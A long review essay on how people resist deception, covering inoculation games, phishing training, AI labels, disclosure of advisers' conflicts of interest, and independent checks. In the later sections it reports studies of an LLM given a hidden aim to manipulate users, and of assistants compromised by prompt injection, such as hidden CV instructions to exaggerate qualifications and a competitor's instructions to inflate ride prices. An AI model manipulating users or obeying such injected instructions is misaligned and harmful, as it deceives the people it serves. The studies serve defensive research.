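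Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden wanted a "broad-spectrum vaccine" that would teach general techniques instead of refuting one claim at a time. Their online game *Bad News* has players spread fake news using six common techniques. A similar exercise for the saver might warn her that sellers choose which figures to show, present an advertisement for an imaginary fund that "doubled in ten years", and ask her what it leaves out.

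Inoculation has a modest effect on average. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies and found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations. This means the average inoculated person finds misinformation less credible than about 64% of uninoculated people do. Inoculation had no detectable effect on whether people were willing to share misinformation.

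The effect also fades. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe experiments by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues on the game *Bad News*. In the first, players still rated fake headlines as less reliable 13 weeks later, but they had taken several tests in between, which may have reminded them of what they had learned. In the second, players took one test straight after the game and another nine weeks later, when the effect was negligible.

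### Better judgement or more suspicion

In many of the early studies, it is hard to tell whether participants got better at telling true from false or just became more suspicious of everything. Maertens and colleagues used 18 fake headlines and 3 true ones in each of two experiments, and left the true ones out of their main analysis.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham restored the true headlines to the analysis. Their measure of discernment can be read as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen true item as more reliable than a randomly chosen fake one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In another study of *Bad News*, discernment rose from 0.75 before the game to 0.78 after it on one set of items, and from 0.83 to 0.84 on another, but chance could explain both changes. On the first set, which was harder to judge, players also became clearly more inclined to call any item false.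 The same pattern appeared overall in the five studies they reanalysed, of *Bad News* and a similar game, when the true and fake items were comparable.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* with a much larger analysis of 33 experiments and 37,025 people. They found that both games and videos made people better at telling real information from misinformation without making them more suspicious overall. The pooled analysis of 42 studies is consistent with this. Inoculation raised the credibility of real information by 0.20 standard deviations, but that credibility should have fallen if people had only become more suspicious.

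The larger analysis is better evidence about inoculation in general, but an average over many games and videos can hide a game that mainly makes players more distrustful. The design of the training seems to matter. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, found that games of this kind worked better when players also practised judging items and got feedback on their answers.

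Even when inoculation improves discernment, the gain can be narrow. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one version of the inoculation made people slightly better at recognizing false statements that supported delaying climate action (by 0.11 standard deviations). It made no meaningful difference to how well they judged false statements supporting action, or true statements.

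### The illusion of invulnerability

People may not use a defence they think they don't need. Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues studied this problem in experiments published in 2002, in which they taught students to tell advertisements with genuine authorities from those with fake ones, such as an actor posing as an expert. Afterwards, the students found the fake authorities less persuasive and the genuine ones more persuasive, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

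Many people believe that deceptive advertising works on others but not on them, a belief called the illusion of invulnerability. The training worked best when it dispelled this illusion by showing students that an advertisement had just fooled them. Telling them they were vulnerable was less effective.

Many employers now do something similar by sending their staff simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining the trick. This "embedded training" reaches people just after they have been fooled, so the 2002 experiments suggest it should work well.

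### Phishing training at work

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of a large healthcare organization in California. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Those in four randomly chosen groups saw a training page if they clicked, while a control group saw only an error message.

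On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The email's content affected how often people clicked far more than training did.

| Subject of the email | Control group who clicked | Trained groups who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |

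The 1.7-point reduction understates how much the pages helped the people who saw them, because employees saw a page only after clicking. About 10% of employees had clicked after the first month, and 56% after the eighth. If roughly 30% of the trained groups had seen a page when a typical later email arrived, and the pages affected nobody else, those people would have clicked about 6 points less often. The 1.7-point figure is still the relevant one for the organization, because an attacker needs only a few people to click, and over half of the employees eventually did.

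Other large trials have been no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports a 15-month study at a company where embedded training was ineffective and may have done harm. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that training helped a little, but Ho and colleagues point out that it did no better than emails warning employees of the consequences of failing future tests. The benefit may have come from the reminder rather than from what the training taught. The 2024 study also found that the training may have made employees overconfident, which would recreate the illusion that Sagarin and colleagues had tried to dispel.

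Laboratory results look much stronger. Junger and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which some methods of training people to spot online fraud had effects of at least one standard deviation. By a common conversion, the effect Ho and colleagues found is about 0.06 standard deviations.

Attention probably explains part of this gap. Volunteers in one laboratory study spent 15 minutes on their training. In the healthcare trial, more than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Employees who completed an interactive version had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who started it but didn't finish. Those who finished may already have been more careful, but employees who completed a static page showed no such advantage, which suggests that the interactive exercise itself helped.

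The tests also differ in how much attention people give to spotting fakes. A laboratory volunteer sorting emails knows that some are fake, while an employee reading about a new vacation policy is probably thinking about the policy rather than whether the email is real. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that multitasking and a heavy load on memory make people much worse at detecting phishing.

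Forgetting explains less than one might expect about why security training often fails to protect people. Earlier studies found that people's scores on security quizzes returned to their old level within one to five months of training. But Ho and colleagues found that employees who had taken their compulsory annual security course in the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before, so the course apparently had no early benefit to lose.

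Some of the earlier successes outside the laboratory may also be illusions. If the healthcare organization had sent the vacation email first and an email about an Outlook password later, the click rate would have fallen from 30.8% to 1.8%, which would have looked like a 94% improvement without a control group.

Hydari and colleagues examined what happened after people clicked, using records of 19,341 university staff and 17 simulated phishing campaigns. Those who clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that clicking without real consequences may embolden people.

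This doesn't show that the training page did harm, because everyone who clicked saw one. The healthcare trial is the better test because people in its control group who clicked saw no training. Training helped slightly in that trial. The university records are more useful for comparing pages. The rise in later clicking almost disappeared after pages that discussed emotions or mental shortcuts and urged people to report suspicious emails. The rise was slightly larger after pages that marked the warning signs on the email.

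### Pointing out an AI's tactics as it uses them

Software could tell people about a deceiver's methods at the moment they need to know. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* with 488 people who asked an LLM for advice. The model had a hidden, harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a related statement was on a scale from 0 to 100.

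About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the model's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a label under it with the kind of pressure it used. This group could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

Without these disclosures, people moved 15.3 points towards the belief the model was promoting, compared with 3.3 points (78% less) when the disclosures were given. People given the disclosures also trusted the model's intentions less (3.5 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.0) and thought its advice was more biased.

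This is a far larger effect than phishing training has had, and good evidence that timely disclosure can protect people from a manipulative model. It is weaker evidence that knowing the tactics protected them, because the interface also showed people the model's hidden aims, and the opening notice alone may have put them on guard. Nobody talked to an honest model, so the experiment can't show whether the disclosures would have made people resist good advice just as strongly.

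People also rarely confronted the model about its motives, even after the software had pointed them out. They did so in fewer than 5% of their messages, argued with the substance of its advice in 28%, and offered no resistance in about 40%. Those who resisted less tended to move further towards the model's aim (a correlation of 0.28), though they may have been easier to persuade anyway.

A more serious limitation is that the software read the tactics from a plan the model wrote before each reply, so it didn't have to detect them in the reply itself. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An LLM's labels hardly matched those of either researcher (0.01 to 0.11). A company could build this kind of disclosure into its own model, but a scammer wouldn't reveal the plan.

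Better detection might not be enough to protect people either. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) collected 1,035 conversations between people and LLMs, and found that existing methods for detecting manipulative tactics did not predict how much people's beliefs changed. This fits Akbulut and colleagues' results on manipulative cues. If an LLM persuades people mainly by supplying a lot of information, software that labels flattery and false urgency could miss most of its influence.

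### Methods that nobody taught

Knowing a deceiver's methods is most useful if it also protects people against new ones. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* tested for this and found an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, which means the average trained person does better than only 54% of untrained people. Fraud may be even harder to guard against this way, since Junger and colleagues note that it comes in countless varieties and that few warning signs apply to most of them.

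A deceiver who knows which signs people have learned to look for can also avoid them. The participants in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) learned nine signs of phishing, including bad grammar. But the phishing emails they then judged contained few obvious writing errors, because the researchers wanted the emails to resemble plausible business emails.

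An outdated lesson can be worse than none. Suppose 60% of phishing emails once contained writing errors, compared with 5% of genuine ones. A well-written email was then less likely to be phishing, with a likelihood ratio of:

0.40 / 0.95 ≈ 0.42

Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that an email was phishing could reasonably lower this to 4.5% if it was well written. If attackers then start using LLMs to write their emails, and only 5% of phishing emails still contain errors, good writing is no longer evidence that an email is legitimate. The chance is still 10%, but a reader who trusts well-written emails will think it is 4.5%. A reader who had never learned that errors were a sign of phishing wouldn't make this mistake.

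The saver could run into the same problem. If she has learned to ask how a fund compares with something else, the adviser can truthfully reply that the average managed fund grew by 30% while his grew by 40%. She may then trust him more, although his fund still did worse than the market.

Some knowledge is harder for a deceiver to get around. Junger and colleagues observe that fraudsters could correct many of the mistakes people notice, for instance by finding out which bank someone uses. Learning how someone's daughter behaves is harder. In frauds where a stranger posed as a relative or friend in need, 47% of the people who escaped said they knew the real person wouldn't act that way. An impostor with access to the daughter's old messages might copy her style, but would still have to ask for money, and some parents knew their daughter would never do that.

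## Whether knowing who is speaking, and why, protects

Most listeners know far less about a speaker than a parent knows about a daughter, and may learn only one fact. If the saver put her question to a chatbot on a fund company's website, that fact might be that it was an AI, that the company had set it up to persuade her, or that the company earned £1,500 if she bought the fund.

Knowing that the source is an AI helps people very little in judging how readily it would recommend a bad fund, because honest and dishonest chatbots are both AIs.

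### AI labels

The European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content, and bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 proposed similar rules. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether such labels make messages less persuasive. They asked 1,601 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, their support for a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The participants then read a message in favour of the policy and rated their support again. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing about the author.

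Support rose by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Messages with the AI label moved people 0.1 points more than messages with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so the label could have removed a small part of the effect, but not most of it. Of those who saw the AI label, 95% believed that an AI was the author, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Older participants moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one. Experience with AI and knowledge of the policy made no detectable difference.

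The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so anyone who discounted a message because of its label would have been discounting a fairly sound argument. The experiment shows that an AI label doesn't make people much more sceptical, but it can't show whether a label would help them reject false claims.

Other studies disagree about whether labels have an effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label, especially compared with arguments attributed to a human expert. In another experiment, the label hardly mattered when the messages were tailored to the reader's personality. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily match how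 far it changes their views, so a reader can think less of an author and still be persuaded by the argument.

### Arguing back less

In a conversation, knowing that the speaker is an AI may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies that Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. In both groups, an LLM wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial opinion. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

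Pilot studies suggested that people were easier to persuade because they saw little point in arguing with an AI. They thought it would be harder to persuade than a person, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Projecting human qualities onto machines can make people too trusting, but here the problem seems to have been that people didn't think the machine had a mind they could change.

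This would also help explain why the labels did so little in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, where participants read a message and could not reply. But it doesn't seem to happen in every conversation. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that an AI changed people's beliefs whether they perceived it as a machine or a person. The topic may matter, since most people can defend their exercise habits from experience, but few can answer detailed evidence about a conspiracy theory.

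Arguing back probably protects people by making them recall their own reasons, which they might not otherwise use. It is less likely to get an AI to correct itself. The consultants who challenged GPT-4's recommendations mostly got more arguments for the same conclusion.

### Knowing that someone wants to persuade

A listener may also know that someone wants to influence her without knowing what they would gain. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment in which Cain and Don Moore tested how much this knowledge helps. They asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, which was then 281 million. Before answering, the students had to say whether the true figure was above or below a suggested figure that was either 50% too high (422 million) or 50% too low (141 million).

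Some students read a warning that whoever suggested the number wanted their answer to be too high, and others read that the person wanted it too low. A third group read that the number was random, and a fourth that the person may have wanted to push them "one way or another". The suggested numbers strongly affected the students' answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. Only about 28 students saw each warning, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The students did have a reason to try, because accurate answers improved their chances of winning $100.

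Psychologists call this pull towards a suggested number anchoring. A student who knows that 422 million is meant to push their estimate too high still has to decide how much to lower it. The disclosures that Smith and colleagues added to a manipulative chatbot worked much better, perhaps because they pointed to particular phrases and the aims behind them. This gave people more to examine than a bare number does.

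### Disclosed conflicts of interest

Regulators often require advisers to disclose what they stand to gain. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested such disclosure with 147 students and six jars of coins. Student advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They suggested a value to another student, the listener, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Listeners earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the listener was accurate, while others earned more when the listener guessed too high. About half of the listeners advised by this second group saw a note in large bold type under the advice that explained how the adviser was paid.

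The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Listener's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the conflicted advisers raise their suggestions by another $4.00. Listeners guessed $6.02 below the advice instead of $3.35 below it, which offset only $2.67 of the increase. Their errors grew significantly. They also earned less per round ($1.25 compared with $1.59), although chance could just about explain that difference.

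Everyone tended to underestimate the value of the jars, but the listeners who saw the disclosure guessed $18.14 on average, which is almost exactly right. They did worse because their individual guesses missed by more in both directions, not because the advisers had pushed them too high overall.

A second experiment, with 261 participants, largely avoided this problem by using house prices, which people judged better. Each listener kept the same adviser for four rounds. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those paid for high guesses suggested $236,000 when nobody disclosed this incentive, and $255,000 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. According to Cain's dissertation, listeners discounted the disclosed advice significantly, which tended to make their guesses more accurate. But Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011),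 in *The Limits of Transparency*, report that listeners still earned less with disclosure than without it.

Advisers may exaggerate more after a disclosure because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel that misleading listeners is more acceptable once they have been warned, an effect called moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both explanations. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less, apparently because they thought listeners would ignore an obvious exaggeration. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger, since people judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came before it.

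Listeners probably corrected too little partly because of anchoring. They may also not have believed that the conflict affected their own adviser. Cain cites research in which many patients accepted that gifts and payments influence doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being influenced. A disclosure can even increase trust if the listener takes it as a sign of honesty.

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two die rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers got a prize only if the person chose the worse roll. When these advisers recommended that roll, 52% of people who didn't know about the conflict of interest followed the advice, compared with 81% of those whose adviser had disclosed it. The second group trusted the advice less but felt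 more pressure to take it. Refusing might have suggested that they thought the adviser was corrupt or that they didn't want to help.

People were far less likely to follow the bad advice when an outside source told them about the conflict privately. So the saver might do better to read about the £1,500 in a document at home than to hear about it from the adviser in person.

### When disclosure works better

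Some later experiments are more favourable to disclosure. Loewenstein and colleagues cite one suggesting that disclosure works better when listeners can punish biased advisers, and another suggesting that people can learn to respond properly after many rounds of feedback. In one of their own experiments, listeners gave less weight to a conflicted adviser when they also heard from an unconflicted one. They did so only if they received both opinions at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

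Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the positive results are often a poor guide to real life. In their view, disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A fund adviser is more likely to believe at least part of what he says, and his client may never find out how good the advice was.

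The negative results have a similar weakness, because most of the advisers in them were anonymous students with no reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had to consider their reputations. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Disclosure could also help without changing how listeners respond, if advisers give up conflicts to avoid disclosing them. The experiments that assigned conflicts to advisers couldn't measure this benefit.

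### The size and direction of a bias

In the cheap-talk model, the receiver knows exactly how biased the sender is and can allow for it, but a disclosure usually reveals only that the sender has a reason to be biased. How much an adviser exaggerates also depends on how tempting he finds the money, how seriously he takes his professional duties, and how he expects the client to react to the disclosure. The adviser himself may not know how much he is exaggerating, because people can come to believe advice they profit from giving.

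In the coin-jar study, advisers who had to disclose their conflict of interest exaggerated their private estimates by an average of $7.10, with a standard deviation of $6.35. A listener who knew the average and subtracted $7.10 from every suggestion would still typically have missed the adviser's real opinion by about $6. The correction would have been far too large for honest advisers and too small for those who exaggerated most.

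The saver has the same difficulty, because knowing about the £1,500 commission doesn't tell her how readily her adviser recommends unsuitable funds. In the earlier example, he recommended most of them, so his recommendation should have raised her confidence from 20% to only 23%. A more scrupulous adviser on the same commission might recommend 90% of suitable funds but just 30% of unsuitable ones. His recommendation would have a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise her confidence to 43%.

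She at least knows that the commission gives him a reason to recommend the fund. Some disclosures don't even reveal the direction of the bias. Cain quotes a notice in which the broker Charles Schwab said that it, its staff or its clients might hold the investments it wrote about, and that it might buy them from or sell them to customers. A reader couldn't tell from this whether to expect too much praise or too little. An AI label has the same limitation, because a chatbot might favour its owner's products, agree with whatever the user already thinks, or have a political slant in either direction.

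### A motive as a reason to check

Knowing a speaker's motive could still help if it prompts people to look harder at the evidence. In *Beware of vested interests*, Gierth and Bromme (2020) gave 507 people in an online study a table of results on whether chocolate milk improves memory more than plain milk. A man on Twitter claimed that the table supported his view, when it showed the opposite. The researchers introduced him as a university scientist, a spokesman for a public health insurer, or a lobbyist for a chocolate milk producer.

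Tables of this kind are easy to misread. Suppose 98 people recover on drug A and 49 don't, while 63 recover on drug B and 21 don't. Drug B has the higher recovery rate, three-quarters against two-thirds, but many people favour drug A because they see the 98.

About 33% of people read the table correctly when the lobbyist argued against his company's product, and about 54% did when he argued for it. When the speaker was the scientist or the insurer's spokesman, the side they took made no detectable difference to how many people read the table correctly, although the researchers had expected people to be wary of the spokesman too.

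In the researchers' statistical model, only people who solved at least four of six numerical problems did better when the lobbyist promoted his own product. This suggests that some people checked more carefully. The table always contradicted the speaker, so people could also have reached the right answer by simply disbelieving the lobbyist, but that would have helped those who were bad with numbers just as much. The estimates were imprecise and came from only 107 people.

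These figures also exclude the 42% of participants who couldn't correctly say afterwards what the speaker's job was. People who never notice who is speaking won't be prompted by the speaker's motive to check the evidence.

### Familiarity with AI

Jillian Fisher and colleagues have studied whether knowing how AI systems work helps people judge what politically biased chatbots tell them. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people familiar with how AI models work are less susceptible to persuasion by them, and suggests that knowing a chatbot makes mistakes may help protect people. However, familiarity with AI wasn't randomly assigned, so something else about these people could explain the difference.

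Other evidence is less encouraging. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people an AI's answers to 40 exam-style questions. Thirty of the answers were wrong. An LLM had written a plausible explanation for each answer, and participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 7.

| Familiarity with AI | Trust when the answer was right | Trust when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
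| Slight | 4.97 | 4.31 | 0.66 |
| Moderate | 4.79 | 4.44 | 0.35 |
| High | 4.81 | 4.46 | 0.35 |
| Expert | 4.59 | 4.17 | 0.42 |

People who called themselves experts told right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the two groups below them. But they gave only 187 ratings, which would have come from about five people, and chance could explain all of their 0.42-point difference. People who were only slightly familiar with AI did best, so the table gives little reason to think that familiarity improves discernment.

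Distrusting AI didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones either. Participants who strongly distrusted AI at the start trusted right and wrong answers almost equally. Those who strongly trusted it rated their trust in right answers at 5.78 and in wrong ones at 4.61. Fan and colleagues count this group among the most vulnerable because it trusted wrong answers more than other groups did, but it was also the best at telling right answers from wrong ones.

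Knowing the subject seems to have been more useful than knowing about AI. When people said they had relied on their own knowledge, they rated right answers 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47. When they said they had relied on the explanation, the ratings were 4.59 and 4.53.

### Assistants turned against their users

People can know that they are using an AI, and be right that its maker means them no harm, without knowing that somebody else has taken control of it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied this with 303 people, most of whom used AI assistants often. Each participant did three everyday or professional tasks with an assistant that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a CV contained hidden instructions for the assistant to exaggerate the candidate's qualifications. In another, a travel assistant added $10 to the price of one company's rides, following instructions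 from a competitor's software.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something unusual | Correctly described the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| A reminder with every reply | 20.0% | – |
| An alert that interrupted suspicious replies | 25.0% | 17.2% |

The often-quoted 8.6% therefore applies only to the weakest warning, which 24% of people remembered seeing. The overall figure was 14.1%. Both figures seem to be rates per task, since Li and colleagues elsewhere count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack. The paper is also inconsistent about how many people saw each warning. It describes three groups of about 100, but its results give groups of 183, 60 and 60.

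Interrupting people with the alert helped most when they could easily check the assistant's work. The share who noticed a problem rose from 6% to 40% for a cover letter and from 10% to 50% for a web search, but only from 8% to 15% for the travel bookings, where they would have had to compare prices elsewhere. The alert also depended on software recognizing a suspicious reply, which may be difficult with a new kind of attack. Because every assistant was compromised, the experiment can't show how often the alerts would have made people suspect an honest one.

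Among the people who missed the attacks, many who had seen the reminders or alerts said they trusted AI assistants more afterwards. One said the alerts had improved their "overall sense of safety". They had taken the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

Frequent users of AI did not notice more attacks than other people (8.0% compared with 10.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). Technical professionals did slightly worse than everyone else under all three warnings. Li and colleagues suggest that these professionals focused on the quality of the assistant's work and assumed it was honest. People's confidence in their ability to spot problems did not predict whether they spotted them.

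Bad experiences with AI seemed to help a little. People who had, or might have had, such an experience noticed 9.5% of attacks, compared with 5.0% for those who hadn't. More than 90% of the people who noticed an attack after seeing reminders or alerts said they would be more cautious in future, but the study didn't check whether they were.

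## Checks that do not require outwitting the deceiver

People usually discover lies by means other than watching the liar. In 2002, Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked people to recall a lie they had been told and how they found out. Junger and colleagues report that 32% of the lies were discovered through a third party, 18% through physical evidence, 8% through an unsolicited confession, and others through some combination of these. People caught only 14.9% of the lies when they heard them. It took them more than a day to discover 60.3% of the lies, and more than a week to discover 39.7%.

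The study could include only lies that somebody had discovered, so the best deceivers are probably missing from it. But it suggests that a listener should look for evidence outside the conversation. She can do this without accusing anyone. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) point out that calling someone a liar on the spot can damage the accuser's reputation, particularly if the accusation is wrong.

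Outside checks rely on something the deceiver doesn't control, such as another person's knowledge or a public record, so a capable deceiver will try to control that too.

### Looking up the source

The education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched historians, professional fact-checkers and Stanford students decide which websites to trust. One task compared an article from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main association of American children's doctors, with one from the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that had broken away from it. Many of the historians and most of the students read the pages closely and did not recognize the Academy as more reliable. The fact-checkers soon left each page to look up the organization behind it on other sites, and all of them chose the Academy. Wineburg and McGrew called this lateral reading. In a later trial, high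 school students who took six lessons in lateral reading improved more at judging online sources than students who had their usual classes.

Lateral reading takes little subject knowledge. The saver could look up the adviser's firm in the regulator's register and read what journalists have written about the fund. But she needs someone independent to have written about it. A deceiver can publish favourable reviews under several names, or trade under a new name so that a search returns only his own pages. Kevin Aslett and colleagues found that people who searched online to assess false news stories became more likely to believe them, particularly when the search returned low-quality sites.

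In *Beyond checking*, Wei and Shang (2026) distinguish between starting a check, doing it well, and reaching a justified conclusion. They describe a study in which 15 students worked on tasks containing an LLM's plausible falsehoods. Seven got the first task wrong even though they had questioned the model again or consulted other sources. With so few students, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 25% to 70%. Wei and Shang note that a model asked to reconsider may repeat an unsupported claim, and that outside sources add little if they all draw on the same original source.

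### Waiting

If the lies in Park's study are typical, waiting a day before acting would give people time to discover about 40% of the lies they eventually discover, and waiting a week about 60%. These figures are probably too high, because people discover some lies only after acting on them, for instance when goods they paid for never arrive.

Even so, waiting can cost much less than it might save. If the saver expects her £50,000 to grow by 5% a year, a week's delay costs her about £48, while leaving the fund early would cost her £2,500. The delay is worthwhile if she has at least a 2% chance of finding a reason not to buy that week, and so avoiding the charge. The effect of a persuasive conversation may also fade, although the experiments that found this measured it after months rather than days.

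The obvious way for a deceiver to counter a delay is to set a deadline. A more patient deceiver uses the delay to build trust, as romance-baiting scammers do when they send friendly messages for weeks before mentioning money. Waiting helps only if the saver uses the time to hear from somebody else or look something up.

### Asking someone the deceiver did not choose

About 40% of the victims in the Dutch fraud survey thought that something could have prevented their loss. The most common suggestion was seeking information (25%), and 16% suggested action by a third party. The victims were judging in hindsight, and people in the same survey who had sought information to avoid one fraud were more often victims of another. Among people who escaped a fraud, only 5.5% had contacted someone they knew or another outsider for help, and 2.2% had contacted their bank or credit card company.

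A second opinion can matter far more than the first. In the earlier example, the saver gave a managed fund a 20% chance of suiting her, and a recommendation from the adviser on commission raised this to only 23%. Suppose she then asks an adviser with no stake in her choice, who recommends 80% of suitable funds and 20% of unsuitable ones. If the second adviser also recommends the fund, her confidence rises to about 55%. If the second adviser does not recommend it, her confidence falls to 7%.

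This calculation assumes that the second adviser forms a separate opinion. The first adviser could defeat the check by recommending an "independent" accountant who works with him, or by giving the saver a misleading summary to take to a real one. He could also persuade her to keep the investment secret. Even an honest friend is a poor choice for a second opinion if the friend has already bought the fund on the first adviser's recommendation.

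### Asking for something that can be verified

According to Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), Levine calls judging people by observation alone a passive strategy and argues that other methods are more accurate, such as asking questions whose answers can be checked. The review *Lie Detection* also points to emerging evidence on how to interview people when independent evidence exists.

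The saver could read the fund's terms first and then ask about the exit charge without mentioning that she has read them. Suppose an honest adviser would wrongly deny the charge 2% of the time, and a dishonest one 50% of the time. A denial is then 25 times as likely to come from a dishonest adviser as from an honest one. If she had thought there was a 10% chance that her adviser was dishonest, a denial should raise her estimate to 74%. A correct answer should lower it only from 10% to about 5%.

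A capable adviser who suspects she can check the charge will tell the truth about it and mislead her about something else. She would still have accurate information about the charge, but his honesty about it would be little evidence that he was honest about the rest.

He can also influence what she thinks to ask. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that an LLM's answers can steer a person's next questions. It also notes that in earlier experiments with human advisers, many of the listeners' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. She would be harder to steer if she wrote down her questions before the conversation. She also needs to look up the answers in records that the adviser didn't supply, since a fraudulent investment site will show whatever balance the fraudster claims.

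### When trust needs reasons

Nobody can make these checks on everything they hear, so listeners need a way to decide when a speaker's word is enough. David Hume thought that people have reason to trust testimony only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid later wrote that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe others, and that they could learn very little otherwise.

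Philosophers still disagree along similar lines. Tyler Burge holds that people may accept any statement they understand unless they have stronger reasons not to. Elizabeth Fricker holds that listeners should always assess a speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) gives an example both can accept. Someone sits in a parked car with closed eyes while a stranger nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener may reasonably believe the descriptions until she opens her eyes and sees that the stranger is blindfolded.

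Discovering the adviser's commission gives the saver a reason for doubt, a little like seeing the blindfold. The philosophers' disagreement matters more when she knows nothing about the speaker, as with a chatbot whose owner she can't identify. Burge's principle would let her believe the chatbot until she sees a reason for doubt, which helps a deceiver who is good at hiding such reasons. Fricker's view demands more of her, but a speaker's manner is a poor guide to honesty. Hume's view seems the most useful here. Most of the honest testimony she has heard came from people with no reason to mislead her, so it gives her little reason to trust someone who profits from her decision.

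A client doesn't need positive reasons for trusting every sentence her financial adviser says. Levy, borrowing from the philosopher Will Fleisher, distinguishes claims that an author argues for from claims that an author only asserts. The adviser may argue that a nervous investor should prefer a steady fund, and she can assess that argument herself. But unless she looks it up, she has to take his word that this fund was steady in the last crash. If a large decision depends on an assertion like that, she needs a reason to believe it besides his word.

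### Choosing between two experts

Default trust doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, because the listener can't believe both. Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He thought novices could do better than the blind trust that the philosopher John Hardwig had considered unavoidable, and examined five kinds of evidence they might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, signs of bias, and track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that novices lack the expertise needed to settle a persistent dispute with any of this evidence.

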